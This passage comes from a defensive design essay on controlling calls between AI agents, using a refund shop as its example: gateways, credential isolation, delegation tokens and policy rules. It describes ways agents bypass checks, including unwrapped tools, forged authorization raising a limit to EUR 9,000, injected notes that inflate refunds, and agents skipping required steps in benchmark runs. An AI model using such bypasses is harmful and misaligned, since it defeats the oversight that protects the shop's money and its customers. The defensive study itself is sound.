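The two cases suggest a general rule that the called side should check inter-agent calls, and network policy should force outbound calls through a separate gateway. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) similarly rates wrappers inside the agent's software as best-effort, and sidecars as strongly resistant to bypass once network policy makes them mandatory. Mandatory routing also makes the logs more useful, because an auditor who finds no record of a call at the gateway can take that as evidence that the call didn't happen, within the traffic that the network policy covers.

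The rule assumes that calls between agents cross a network. A handoff in the OpenAI Agents SDK can happen inside one program, without passing through a sidecar or gateway. Toyoda and colleagues therefore mark delegation to another agent as only conditionally covered at every position above the kernel. Coverage depends, for example, on whether the second agent inherits the first one's checks. The shop should move the payments agent into its own pod and replace the handoff with a network message. This takes some work, because the developers must decide which parts of the conversation to send, but it also keeps the front agent from reaching the payments agent's tools through a shared process.

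By default, an Istio proxy accepts both unencrypted traffic and mutual TLS, in which each side proves its identity with a certificate. A check that depends on knowing the caller needs the strict setting, which refuses unencrypted traffic. A new network policy may leave existing connections open, so Istio advises that operators may need to restart the proxies after a change.

A newer "ambient" mode moves the proxy out of the pod and runs one on each machine. A compromised application can still send any traffic, but it no longer controls the proxy that handles that traffic. The risk moves to the machine's proxy, which holds the private keys of every application running there. In either mode, the trusted computing base includes Istio's control plane, because it can reprogram the proxies and issue certificates, and the Kubernetes server that stores the policies, because anyone who controls that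 server can delete them.

*Meshlib* (2026) moves a service mesh's HTTP rules back into an optional library inside the application to avoid the delay of a proxy. That may suit ordinary services whose code the operator trusts. For an agent that runs model-written commands, it would bring back much of the weakness of a framework hook.

### Keeping credentials away from agents

A gateway is easier to make mandatory if the agents hold no credentials that work without it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that a static API key works for anyone who has it. The service receiving it cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. If the payments agent holds the payment provider's key, anything that can run a command in its environment may be able to issue refunds.

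Yet this arrangement is common. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many frameworks guide developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables, which programs started by the agent can usually read. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare, found keys scattered across shell start-up files, project settings and configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

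Another component should hold the key instead. In the healthcare design, a credential proxy runs in a separate container beside the agent's. The agent sends the proxy a request without a key, and the proxy adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. The proxy also limits the rate, size and destinations of requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the proxy, but cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere.

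Istio warns that a compromised application may extract private keys from its sidecar, so a credential proxy in the same pod as the application needs stronger isolation than an Istio sidecar has. A key that can be used to move money is safer in a gateway in a separate pod.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the shared gateway that PayPal's staff and applications use to call AI models. A developer or application identifies itself with an internal credential. The gateway checks the request and obtains the outside vendor's credential, which it never returns to the caller. More than 12,000 developers use the system, so holding credentials centrally can work in a large company. However, this evidence covers only calls to models, and PayPal is still working on extending the gateway to tool calls and autonomous agents.

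Keeping the key out of an agent's hands does not by itself limit what the agent can do with it. If the gateway adds the key to any request it receives, the payments agent can still order a EUR 5,000 refund. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) therefore proposes a local broker that offers the agent narrow actions instead of general use of a secret. In the shop, the gateway would offer a "refund this order" action and check the amount and approval, instead of relaying any message to the payment provider.

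This change already fixes one of the worst problems in the audit, the shell's unchecked route to the payment provider. Once the key is at the gateway, the shell may still reach the provider, but the provider will reject a refund request without a valid key. The shop must also cancel the old key, because copies may remain in files and logs.

### Closing the network and local routes

An agent without keys might still reach a service that accepts anonymous requests, or write to a file whose instructions another agent follows. Khan's table lists ways to make sure that side effects go through SoundGate, his external gate. The version below includes the additional file controls he tested.

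| Way of directing calls to the gate | What enforces it | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| A wrapper around each tool | Developers' discipline | Any tool that a developer forgets to wrap |
| A linter, which scans code for unwrapped calls | Best-effort analysis | Calls whose target the program chooses while running, and code inside outside libraries |
| A network namespace containing only the gate | The kernel's network routing | Files, local messaging and shared memory |
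| An eBPF filter on network system calls | The kernel, at each call | Files, local messaging and shared memory |
| A seccomp profile, with Landlock for files | The kernel, by denying listed operations | Any local channel that the profile omits |

The wrapper is a few lines of code that call the gate for permission before a tool acts. It can cover every kind of side effect, but only in the tools that have it. A linter catches some missing wrappers before the software runs. Khan presents the linter as a way to reduce accidents among well-meaning developers, since it cannot follow every call a program might make.

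The next two methods restrict the network. A network namespace gives a process its own view of the network. Khan put the agent framework and the gate inside a namespace that had only the loopback address, which a machine uses to connect to itself. Connections to the gate worked, and the kernel refused connections to anything outside. He repeated this with all five Python frameworks in his study, and the gate still blocked the faults he had measured earlier.

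Those tests used scripted plans instead of live models, so the agents needed no outside connection. A real agent usually has to contact a model provider. That connection also needs to go through a gateway, or the shop will have to open a second outbound route for it. A gateway like PayPal's can handle this traffic.

The second network method uses eBPF, which lets an administrator attach small programs to points inside the kernel. Khan attached four, covering connections and individual messages over IPv4 and IPv6. They allow traffic only to the gate's address and return an error for any other. This method doesn't need a separate network for each agent. On some kernels, an administrator may also have to disable io_uring, another interface through which programs can request network operations.

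Loopback connections can let agents on the same machine bypass the gateway. AgentBouncer lets an agent's tools connect only to its network proxy and to loopback addresses, on the grounds that loopback traffic can't carry data off the machine. That is reasonable for one coding agent, but if the shop ran all three agents on the same machine and network, the front agent could call the payments agent directly over loopback. Running the agents in separate pods or namespaces closes this route.

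Neither network method covers side effects that start inside the machine, such as writing a line to the nightly refund file, which involves no network traffic. To block these, Khan used seccomp, a Linux feature that can refuse chosen system calls. Without seccomp, an unwrapped test tool could write a file, open a local messaging channel and create shared memory. Seccomp blocked all three but still let the tool send a request to the gate.

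Khan's seccomp profile blocked all file writing, which is too strict for many agents. Landlock, another Linux feature, can allow writing only in particular folders. In Khan's test, a tool could write to its own working folder once the gate had approved the write, but the kernel blocked writes to a shared location. This setup did not restrict reading, so confidential files needed separate protection.

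In the shop, the records agent would get its own working folder and lose access to the folder that holds the refund file. If the shop wants to keep the nightly run, only the gateway's service should be able to write to the file. Every new line would then go through the same check as a refund request sent by message. The developers could instead replace the file with requests to the payments agent's entrance, leaving one fewer route to protect.

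Khan prefers the eBPF filter where the kernel supports it, and the namespace where an operator can accept complete network isolation. He would rely on wrappers and linters only where neither is available, and he adds the seccomp profile wherever local channels matter. All of these controls depend on the kernel working correctly and on the tool being unable to gain higher privileges. They also don't protect against a dishonest approver.

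### What happens when a developer forgets the wrapper

Suppose a developer at the shop adds a second refund tool for gift cards and forgets the wrapper. The tool contacts a separate gift card company, whose interface accepts requests from the shop's network without a key. If the shop relies on wrappers alone, the tool works immediately. It issues refunds above EUR 200 without approval, and the gate has no record of them. The developer has no reason to suspect a problem, because the refunds go through.

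With either of Khan's network controls in place, the same tool fails on its first attempt to contact the company. The kernel returns an error such as "network is unreachable" or "operation not permitted", and no refund is made. The developer has to find out why and fix the tool by sending the request through the gate. The forgotten wrapper is now an ordinary bug that appears when someone runs the tool.

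The network rule applies Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults to routes instead of permissions. Developers can still carelessly write a call that skips the checkpoint, but the network blocks it instead of letting it through unchecked.

The protection depends on how narrow the rule is. If the shop lets the payments pod contact the gift card company directly, perhaps to fix the error quickly, the tool will work again without a check. Each new exception to the network policy opens a route around the check, so the developer who wants it should not be the only person who can approve it. Similarly, an unwrapped tool that stays within one machine will produce a useful error only if the seccomp or Landlock rules cover the channel it uses.

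### Missing context and a single point of failure

A check far from the agent has less information about why the agent is making a call, so it can block safe calls or allow harmful ones. In Joos and Pradel's tests, an earlier monitor that could not read the address or content of web requests classified the connection as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks. AgentBouncer, which sends web traffic through a proxy that can read both, did so in two. But AgentBouncer did not show its language model what a program was writing to a file, and five of 20 attacks that planted harmful commands in a start-up file succeeded.

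More context from the agent does not always help, because the agent may be repeating a stranger's words. AgentBouncer gives its language model the user's task and the agent's explanation of each tool call. Attacks that placed instructions in the task succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for other attacks, though mostly where the action was not clearly harmful. For a refund, the gateway should look up the amount already paid, the customer's order and the manager's approval in the shop's own records. It can also receive the front agent's explanation, but should treat it as an unverified claim.

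Some context is available only to a shared gateway. If the shop ran two payments agents, each could keep its refunds below a daily limit while their total exceeded it. A hook in either agent would not detect this unless the two shared their records. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that a gateway cannot enforce policy on an agent's reasoning, on what it reads from memory or on actions inside a code sandbox. It suggests using a sidecar to apply local rules and a central gateway to apply rules that concern several agents.

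The shop can do something similar with a framework hook. The hook would catch most honest mistakes early, and the gateway would check the refund again and make the final decision. If someone disabled the hook, the shop would lose some helpful error messages, but the gateway would still enforce the EUR 200 limit.

The other objection is that if a shared gateway fails closed, its outage stops every agent that depends on it. PayPal accepts this for access control and reports 99.999% availability for its gateway, which runs in several regions. It reduces the risk by blocking traffic only for the functions that require it. The gateway rejects requests if the service that decides on access is down, but lets them continue if the service that collects metrics is down. When a policy update fails to load, the gateway keeps the last version that worked.

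Security is the more serious part of this objection. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway is a high-value target because it handles credentials for every provider. Without it, those credentials would be spread among many agents that read text from strangers. A gateway that runs fixed code and never acts on that text is easier to defend than those agents, but a breach of it would do more damage.

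An organization can limit that damage by using more than one gateway. Istio suggests this for waypoints, its standalone proxies, because a compromised one can read, change or drop all the traffic it serves. The shop could send refunds through their own small gateway, which holds only the payment provider's key, and send model calls and order lookups through another. If the refund gateway failed, customers would wait longer for their money, but the front agent could still answer their questions.

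## Establishing who is asking and on whose authority

The shop's gateway can now hold every refund request, but like Anderson's monitor, it needs reliable identification of the caller. Identification alone is not enough, because an agent can prove its identity and still pass on a request it had no right to make.

### The confused deputy

The payments agent is allowed to refund any order, while the front agent is only allowed to request refunds, and only on the current customer's orders. Suppose a customer's message leads the front agent to request a EUR 180 refund on a stranger's order. The payments agent confirms that the request came from the front agent, that the order exists and that the amount is below EUR 200, then pays the refund. The call passes every check, even though neither the customer nor the front agent had the right to move that money.

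This fault is called the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

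Hardy considered making the compiler check file names and found no version that worked. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one, and any list of forbidden names would need constant updates. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to indicate which one applied to a particular write. The payments agent has the same problem when it receives a bare request to refund an order.

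Language models make the fault more likely. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them, so an agent tends to treat another agent's request as approved.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) formally defines a confused deputy as one that exercises a privilege as a consequence of a request from a user who lacks that privilege. Taken literally, the definition also covers a legitimate refund, because the front agent can never pay anyone itself. The shop therefore needs to record the right to make a payment separately from the right to cause one. The front agent has the right to cause a refund on the current customer's orders, and the payments agent becomes a confused deputy only when it acts on a request outside that right.

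### What the called agent must verify

The original request is harder to verify in a longer chain of calls. Suppose the front agent asks the records agent to confirm that a customer has returned a kettle, and the records agent then asks the payments agent to refund EUR 45. The payments agent can authenticate the records agent, its direct caller, but this doesn't show what the front agent asked for or for which customer. Proof of the original permission isn't enough by itself either, since someone could copy it and attach it to a different request.

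The payments agent's entrance check therefore has to establish three things:

- **The sender.** The records agent really sent this message, and nobody changed it on the way.
- **The inherited authority.** The refund falls within what the front agent could ask for when the chain began.
- **Freshness.** Neither the request nor the authority behind it is a repeat.

To check that a request is fresh, the payments agent needs separate records of the message numbers it has seen and the permissions that have been used. Every agent that forwards a request creates a new message, so a new and correctly signed request can carry a permission that the shop has already used. If the payments agent recorded only message numbers, the records agent could collect the same EUR 45 again the next day.

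The rule for inherited authority is attenuation. Let S(i) be the scope at hop i, meaning the set of effects that the agent at that point in the chain may cause. Attenuation requires that

S(i+1) ⊆ S(i)

at every hop. It follows that the last agent's scope lies inside the first agent's, however long the chain is. If the front agent may cause a refund of up to EUR 45 on the kettle order, the records agent may pass on that right or a smaller one, such as EUR 30. It may not pass on EUR 60. Attenuation therefore limits how far a right can spread along a chain, a question with no general answer when agents may pass on rights freely.

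The chain also needs a legitimate start. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires cryptographic proof that the authority at every hop traces back to a grant by a person. In the shop, that person would be the manager who lets the front agent request refunds for logged-in customers. These ideas are still new. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes narrowing authority at each hop as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

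### What six national agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends that developers build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates, and that agents use mutual TLS for every call to another agent or to a service. It is joint guidance with two US agencies and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

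Operators should also keep a trusted registry that ties each identity to its authorized roles, periodically compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse any agent or key that isn't in it. If a developer at the shop started a second payments agent with a new key, the gateway would reject its calls until someone registered it.

The agencies want a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, rather than treating a successful login as permission for the rest of the session. They also want credentials issued only when needed for high-impact actions, and a central policy decision point that verifies identity and authorization on each request. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, or start unapproved delegation without an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants.

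A scenario in the guidance shows why checking an agent's identity is not enough. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. Because the actions run under a trusted identity, the logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

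The agencies' advice on delegation is less exact than their advice on identity. They recommend keeping a record of grants but don't say that each grant must fit inside the previous one, so a shop could follow the identity advice completely and still have a confused deputy. They also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that pays out money.

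### The NTNU reimbursement experiment

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested how the checks on senders, authority and freshness work together. Their experiment at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) used A2A and invented health data. A client starts a reimbursement claim. The patient agent sets out the maximum amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment and action that are authorized. The hospital agent validates the claim, and the insurance agent decides on it. All four parties know the path in advance.

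The researchers built four configurations, each adding a layer to the one before.

| Configuration | What it adds | Median security processing | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing; the plain A2A workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | A signed statement of the current caller's identity and context | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of the original authorization, its path, its expiry time and a single-use number | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
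| C3 | A new signature on each request, covering its sender, receiver, text and attached evidence | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The C2 evidence contains a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the authorization changes. The insurance agent recomputes the hash from the details it receives and compares the two. The layers must also be consistent. For example, the agent that signed the request must be the caller named in the context, and the path must end at the agent doing the checking. If any required check fails, the request stops before the receiving agent's application code runs.

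Donno and colleagues then tried 15 adversarial conditions. They impersonated a sender and altered the request text, the caller's context and the authorization evidence. They changed each of the five authorization details in turn, added an unauthorized participant, substituted a different destination and widened a scope. They also presented expired evidence, a repeated request and a repeated authorization. The prototype rejected 14 of the 15 and accepted the widened scope.

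All 400 ordinary runs succeeded, and the prototype rejected all 500 repetitions of five of the attacks. The researchers note that these repetitions show consistent behavior on known inputs and don't estimate how many unfamiliar attacks the system would catch. The median time for local processing, excluding the network, was 5.11 ms. One run in 20 took more than about 13 ms.

The replay protection needs more work before a shop could rely on it. Each agent kept its list of used numbers in its own process, so a restart erased the list. The researchers didn't test two copies of a request arriving together, or several copies of the insurance agent running at once. The shop should keep its list in a database that every copy of the payments agent shares and that records each number in one indivisible step.

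### The widened scope and the EUR 9,000 limit

In the accepted case, the researchers added "approve reimbursement" to the scope that the patient agent passed to the hospital agent. The path check confirmed that the right participants appeared in the right order and that the path ended at the insurance agent. It did not compare each hop's scope with the next, so a valid path did not imply that S(i+1) ⊆ S(i). The test covered only the path check. In a complete request, an outsider would need the key that protects the evidence to make the same change. The repair is to add the scope comparison at every hop.

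A separate experiment found a more serious weakness, which a legitimate participant could exploit. C2 protects its evidence with an HMAC, a code computed from a message and a secret key. The receiver checks the code by recomputing it with the same key, so anyone who can check a code can also create one. The researchers gave the hospital agent this shared key as well as its own signing key. The agent changed the maximum from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000 and produced matching evidence, and the request passed every check, including those in the insurance application.

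The HMAC correctly proved that some holder of the key had produced the evidence, but the insurance agent needed proof that the patient agent had authorized the amount. If the shop's agents also shared one secret, the records agent could rewrite the front agent's EUR 45 limit just as easily.

To fix this, the patient agent would sign the authorization with a private key that no other agent has, and the others would check the signature with the matching public key. The hospital agent could forward the EUR 120 limit but couldn't produce a valid signature for EUR 9,000. Every participant in the prototype already had a key pair for signing messages, so the change would probably be small. A larger system would also need a way to distribute, replace and cancel keys.

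An origin signature fixes the outer limit of the authority, but the missing scope comparison is still needed because an intermediary could pass on more of that authority than the next agent should have. Donno and colleagues suggest two other designs. In one, each agent signs its own delegation statement. In the other, intermediaries hold tokens that they can only restrict.

### Narrowing by infrastructure

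In Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, the infrastructure calculates the scope at each hop, so there is no agent-written scope to check. The calculation is

S(i+1) = S(i) ⊓ Role(i+1)

where Role(i+1) is the standing scope of the next agent's job. A scope lists permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, along with prohibited combinations of actions. The ⊓ operation keeps only the permissions found in both scopes and adds their prohibitions together. If the front agent's scope covers the kettle order and the payments agent's role covers refunds on all orders, the payments agent may refund only the kettle order during this task.

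Under the formula, the front agent's scope must include refunds, because otherwise the intersection would contain none and the payments agent couldn't issue any. The front agent still can't pay anyone, since it has no credential for the payment provider. Scopes should therefore describe the effects an agent may cause, while credentials determine which agent can carry them out.

The formula would also block the chain through the records agent, whose role is only to read orders. The shop could add refunds to that role, but it would be better for the front agent to get the confirmation and then ask the payments agent for the refund directly. That shortens the chain and keeps refund authority away from an agent that doesn't need it.

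Muruaga also gives each chain a budget. Part of it limits the "blast radius", a score for the damage an agent could do through the resources it can reach. Each agent inherits the amount earlier agents have used, so if the limit is 1.0 and the front agent has used 0.6, the payments agent starts with 0.4 left. Otherwise, an agent could renew its budget by delegating to another. Muruaga proves that the set of reachable resources can never grow from one hop to the next, because neither the scope nor the remaining budget can grow. The set can stay the same size, however, if the roles are too broad.

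He tested the system on 99 delegation scenarios with chains of two to eight hops. It correctly allowed 23 and refused the other 76. Its checks took 0.24 ms or less in 99% of measurements on an idle machine. The full system, which has several checks besides narrowing, also blocked some legitimate work. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in ordinary agent tasks, task completion fell by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approval and by 13.9 without it.

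This kind of narrowing would not have caught the EUR 9,000 claim, because the action and the resource were within scope and only the amount was wrong. Muruaga leaves such details to other checks. On InjecAgent, a similar benchmark, 60.4% of the attacks aimed at direct harm still succeeded, each through a single permitted action.

### Tokens that holders can only restrict

Muruaga's method relies on shared infrastructure that tracks the whole chain. Where agents have no such infrastructure, a token sent with the request can carry the authority.

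Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a token whose holder can add conditions but can't remove them. Suppose the shop's refund gateway issues one:

1. The gateway computes a code, HMAC(root key, token number), and gives the front agent the token number and the code.
2. The front agent adds the condition "kettle order only". It computes a new code from this condition, using the previous code as the key, and passes on only the new one.
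3. The records agent adds "at most EUR 45" in the same way.
4. The gateway starts from its root key, recomputes the whole sequence and checks the refund against every condition.

The payments agent can't remove the EUR 45 condition without the code from step 2, which it can't work out from the code it received. Adding "at most EUR 9,000" wouldn't raise the limit, because the earlier condition still applies. A condition can also require proof from another service, so the gateway could issue a token for larger refunds that works only with a fresh confirmation from the service where managers record approvals.

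Only a holder of the root key can verify a macaroon, and the same key can create new ones. This is safe if the gateway does all the checking. If the records and payments agents also had to verify tokens, they would need the root key, and the weakness that NTNU found would return.

Biscuit, a newer token format, avoids this by using public-key signatures. Each holder appends a signed block of restrictions, and anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the token. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds the Agent Identity Protocol on this format, adding identities for agents and a standard way to carry tokens over MCP, A2A and ordinary web requests. In one example, an orchestrator starts with every tool and a budget of USD 5.00. It gives a research agent only search and browsing, with USD 0.50, and that agent gives a temporary helper only search, with USD 0.10. Each block must also state the purpose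 of the delegation.

The protocol rejected all 600 attempted attacks in Prakash's tests, which covered six kinds of attack, including widened scopes. Ordinary signed tokens missed two kinds, delegation beyond the permitted depth and delegation with no stated purpose. That comparison favors the protocol somewhat, since ordinary tokens have no rules about depth or purpose. In a test with live models, the protocol added only 2.35 ms to a task that took about 2.7 seconds.

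The budget in these tokens is a ceiling for each token, not a running total. The protocol also doesn't stop someone from replaying a token before it expires. Someone could therefore use a token for a EUR 45 refund twice unless the gateway also records which tokens it has accepted.

Verification also adds to the trusted computing base. The Agent Identity Protocol expresses restrictions in Datalog, a small logic language, so each verifier must run a Datalog engine. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a simpler design in which every narrowing is a set intersection plus a signature check. This design should be easier to verify completely, though plain sets can't express every condition a logic language can.

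### Capabilities, policy lookups and revocation

These tokens are capabilities, unforgeable objects that give their holder permission to do a particular thing. Hardy proposed capabilities to solve the confused deputy problem. The compiler would hold one for its statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging file. A user with no right to write to the billing file could not supply a capability for it. Similarly, the front agent would pass the payments agent a token for the kettle order, and the payments agent would have to use that token instead of its general right to pay. A request about a stranger's order would fail because the front agent would have no token for that order.

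The alternative is to authenticate the caller and look up its rights in a policy, which keeps the permissions in one place where people can read and change them. But a lookup based only on the direct caller repeats the original mistake, so the rule must also check the authority that the caller inherited.

If holding a capability token is enough to authorize a call, a thief can use a stolen one. *Proof-of-Continuity* adds that holding a token doesn't show that the authority continues from the current request. For example, a payments agent that serves two customers at once might hold a valid token for each and use the wrong one. Tying each token to one agent and one session prevents most of this misuse.

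Revocation is the strongest argument for a lookup. When a manager deletes a rule, the next lookup fails, but a token is harder to revoke because copies of it may be anywhere. Birgisson and colleagues list four ways to deal with this: make tokens expire quickly, require fresh proof with each use, check an outside record such as a revocation list, or split the authority among several credentials that the holder must collect again. Prakash prefers to use tokens that last less than an hour instead of a revocation system, but a compromised agent could still pay refunds for most of that hour, which is a long time.

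The two approaches work well together. In *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), a policy engine decides on each request and issues a signed token if it approves, and a separate gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. The payment token in the sample policy lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. When an agent delegates a token, the action and resource stay the same, the budget and lifetime can't grow, and the number of further delegations allowed must fall. The gateway checks every link back to the original token, including whether anyone has revoked it.

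In controlled tests, the system rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Checking a three-level chain took a median of 0.15 ms. Because delegation can't change the resource, an agent with a token for all orders can't narrow it to one order before passing it on. In the shop, the policy engine would have to issue a token for a single refund on a single order from the start.

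Revocation also has to reach agents that are already working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that when someone shuts down a supervising agent, the agents it delegated to may keep running, and that a change in permissions must interrupt a task in progress. Suppose a manager suspends refunds while the payments agent is halfway through the nightly file of refunds. The gateway can block the remaining refunds only if it checks authority for each one, rather than once when the run begins.

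## Writing rules for which agent may ask another to do what

Once the shop's gateway can establish who sent a request and what authority came with it, someone has to write the rules for deciding whether to allow it. This section develops three rules for the shop. A per-call rule uses only the request, an order rule also uses earlier calls, and an influence rule uses the messages and data that led to the request.

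### From a request to a decision

Cedar's documentation describes a request with four parts: a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource (what the action affects) and a context (any other facts). The engine tests every rule against the request. It allows the request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. Otherwise, it denies the request.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon's cloud business, uses a refund tool as its example. The shop's per-call rule could take a similar form, with amounts in cents:

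```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"front",
  action == Action::"requestRefund",
  resource
) when { resource.customer == context.customer };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"requestRefund",
  resource
) unless { context.amountCents <= 20000 || context.approved };
```

The permit lets the front agent request refunds on the current customer's orders. The forbid stops anyone from requesting more than EUR 200 without approval. The gateway fills in the customer from the login and the approval from the shop's records, not from the front agent's message.

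| Request | Does the permit match? | Does the forbid match? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front agent, EUR 45, customer's own order | Yes | No | Allow |
| Front agent, EUR 350, customer's own order, no approval | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| Front agent, EUR 45, a stranger's order | No | No | Deny |
| Marketing agent, EUR 45, any order | No | No | Deny |

If the EUR 200 limit were inside the permit, it would apply only to that permit. A colleague might later add a permit for refunds to loyalty-club members and forget the limit, and the front agent could then request EUR 5,000 for any member. A forbid rule prevents this because it applies whichever permit matched. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system for checking agents' tool calls that handles this with a separate kind of rule called a requirement. If a call fails a requirement, a broad permit cannot allow it.

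The order in which the engine reads the rules does not affect the result. AWS has proved this about Cedar's decision procedure, and has also proved that it denies by default and that a forbid overrides any permit. The shop's finance team can therefore read the EUR 200 rule by itself and know that no current or future permit overrides it.

Errors are the one exception. If a request has no amount, the forbid rule has nothing to compare with 20,000 and produces an error. Cedar then skips that rule, the permit still matches, and the decision is allow. Cedar's designers chose this behavior because otherwise adding one faulty rule to a hundred working ones could block every request. Cedar's response also lists any errors, so the application can decide differently. For refunds, the shop's enforcement point should block the call if the response lists any errors.

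### Why rules should list what is allowed

One reason to list what is allowed, rather than what is forbidden, is Saltzer and Schroeder's point that mistakes in a list of permissions are easier to notice. Another is that a rule doesn't match when it depends on a fact that nobody supplied. If the rule is a permit, the call fails, but if it is a prohibition, the call may go through.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system for enforcing rules on agents. One of its rules blocked certain actions if the user or operator hadn't authorized the destination. The rule didn't apply to calls with an empty destination field, because they contained no unauthorized destination. Palumbo and colleagues added another rule to block those calls.

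A list of prohibitions needs a fix like this for every case its author didn't foresee. A permit that requires an authorized destination already excludes a request that leaves the field empty. Lists of permissions are also often shorter. Refunds need only two of the shop's six ordered pairs of agents: front to records and front to payments.

The shop should use permits to define who may ask for what, and keep prohibitions for the few limits that must hold whatever the permits allow, such as the EUR 200 rule.

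### Rules on the order of calls

The per-call rule would let the front agent request a EUR 45 refund on a kettle that the customer still has. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls such a rule stateless, because it depends only on information that comes with the request. A stateless rule can cap one transfer but can't take earlier transfers into account. The shop's order rule therefore adds the condition that the front agent may request a refund only after the records agent has confirmed the return of the same order.

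One way to write rules about the order of calls is a permitted call graph, which shows which agent may call which at each point in a task. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, proposes such a defense, called ControlValve. It generates the permitted graphs for a system of agents and keeps every run within them. Each call must also satisfy its own rules, which ControlValve generates without worked examples. The paper also found that asking a language model whether a message between agents is relevant to the task is not a reliable check.

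A graph with one point per agent would be too weak for the shop. It would have arrows from the front agent to the records agent and to the payments agent, and nothing would make the front agent follow the first arrow before the second. The graph needs a separate point for each stage:

1. The front agent has a customer's message. It may call the records agent.
2. The records agent has the question. It may only return an answer.
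3. The front agent has confirmation of the return. It may now call the payments agent about that order.
4. The payments agent has the request. It may call the refund tool once and report back.

This graph doesn't include calls from the records agent to the payments agent, so the gateway would block such a call even if both agents had valid credentials. A person should review a generated graph before use, and the shop should lock it before any customer's message arrives. Otherwise, a message could affect which calls the graph permits, even though the graph is meant to limit what messages can do.

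*Sapien* (2026) reaches a similar result with patterns of tool calls. It adds the proposed call to the history and permits the call only if the resulting sequence could be the start of an allowed one. The patterns can also carry values from one step to the next, which the shop needs because confirming the return of a toaster shouldn't allow a refund on a kettle.

Amazon already sells a service that enforces rules about the order of actions. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on a session's history. One sample rule permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and the same number of shares came back within the previous hour. The shop's rule has the same form, with a refund in place of the sale and a confirmed return in place of the approval.

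Such a rule must count either requests or responses. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) retells an AWS example in which an agent may transfer at most USD 5,000 in total. Three requests to transfer USD 2,000 each arrive together, before any transfer has finished. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because there are no responses yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. A rule that enforces a prerequisite must check responses instead. The shop's order rule must look for the records agent's answer, because the question alone doesn't prove anything about the kettle.

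In AWS's service, the caller also supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. A rule that requires an earlier step still holds, because the refund fails without a recorded confirmation. But a limit restarts from zero, so an agent could get around a per-session cap on refunds by opening another session. The shop should keep its daily refund total in its own database, where a new session doesn't reset it.

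When an agent takes steps in the wrong order, the violation is easy to overlook because the outcome can still be right. Palumbo and colleagues reviewed 1,368 runs, made without policy enforcement, of the retail tasks in τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. In 17 runs, the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer, which the written policy prohibited. The benchmark gave 13 of those runs full marks because it mainly grades the final state of the database.

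### Rules on what influenced a call

Suppose a customer returns a kettle that cost EUR 45. The warehouse finds it damaged and reports that the shop should refund EUR 10. The customer has also typed "Inspection complete, full refund agreed" in a note on the order. The front agent reads both and requests a refund of EUR 45. The amount is below EUR 200 and the return is on record, so the per-call rule and the order rule both allow the request. To block it, the shop needs a rule about where the amount came from.

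To support such rules, FORGE first records events as the agents run. Each message, tool call and result becomes a point in an event graph, with arrows leading to it from the events that went into producing it. A model's output gets an arrow from every message in the history the model received. These arrows show possible influence, since FORGE can't determine which messages the model relied on. An extra arrow may cause a rule to block a harmless call, and a missing one may cause it to miss an influence it should have caught.

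A graph suits this purpose better than a time-ordered log because several agents may be working at once. If another customer's message arrives just before the refund request, the log lists the message before the request, but no chain of arrows in the graph connects them.

FORGE then applies rules in Datalog, a small logic language first developed for databases. Adapted to the shop, the rules might look like this, where ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

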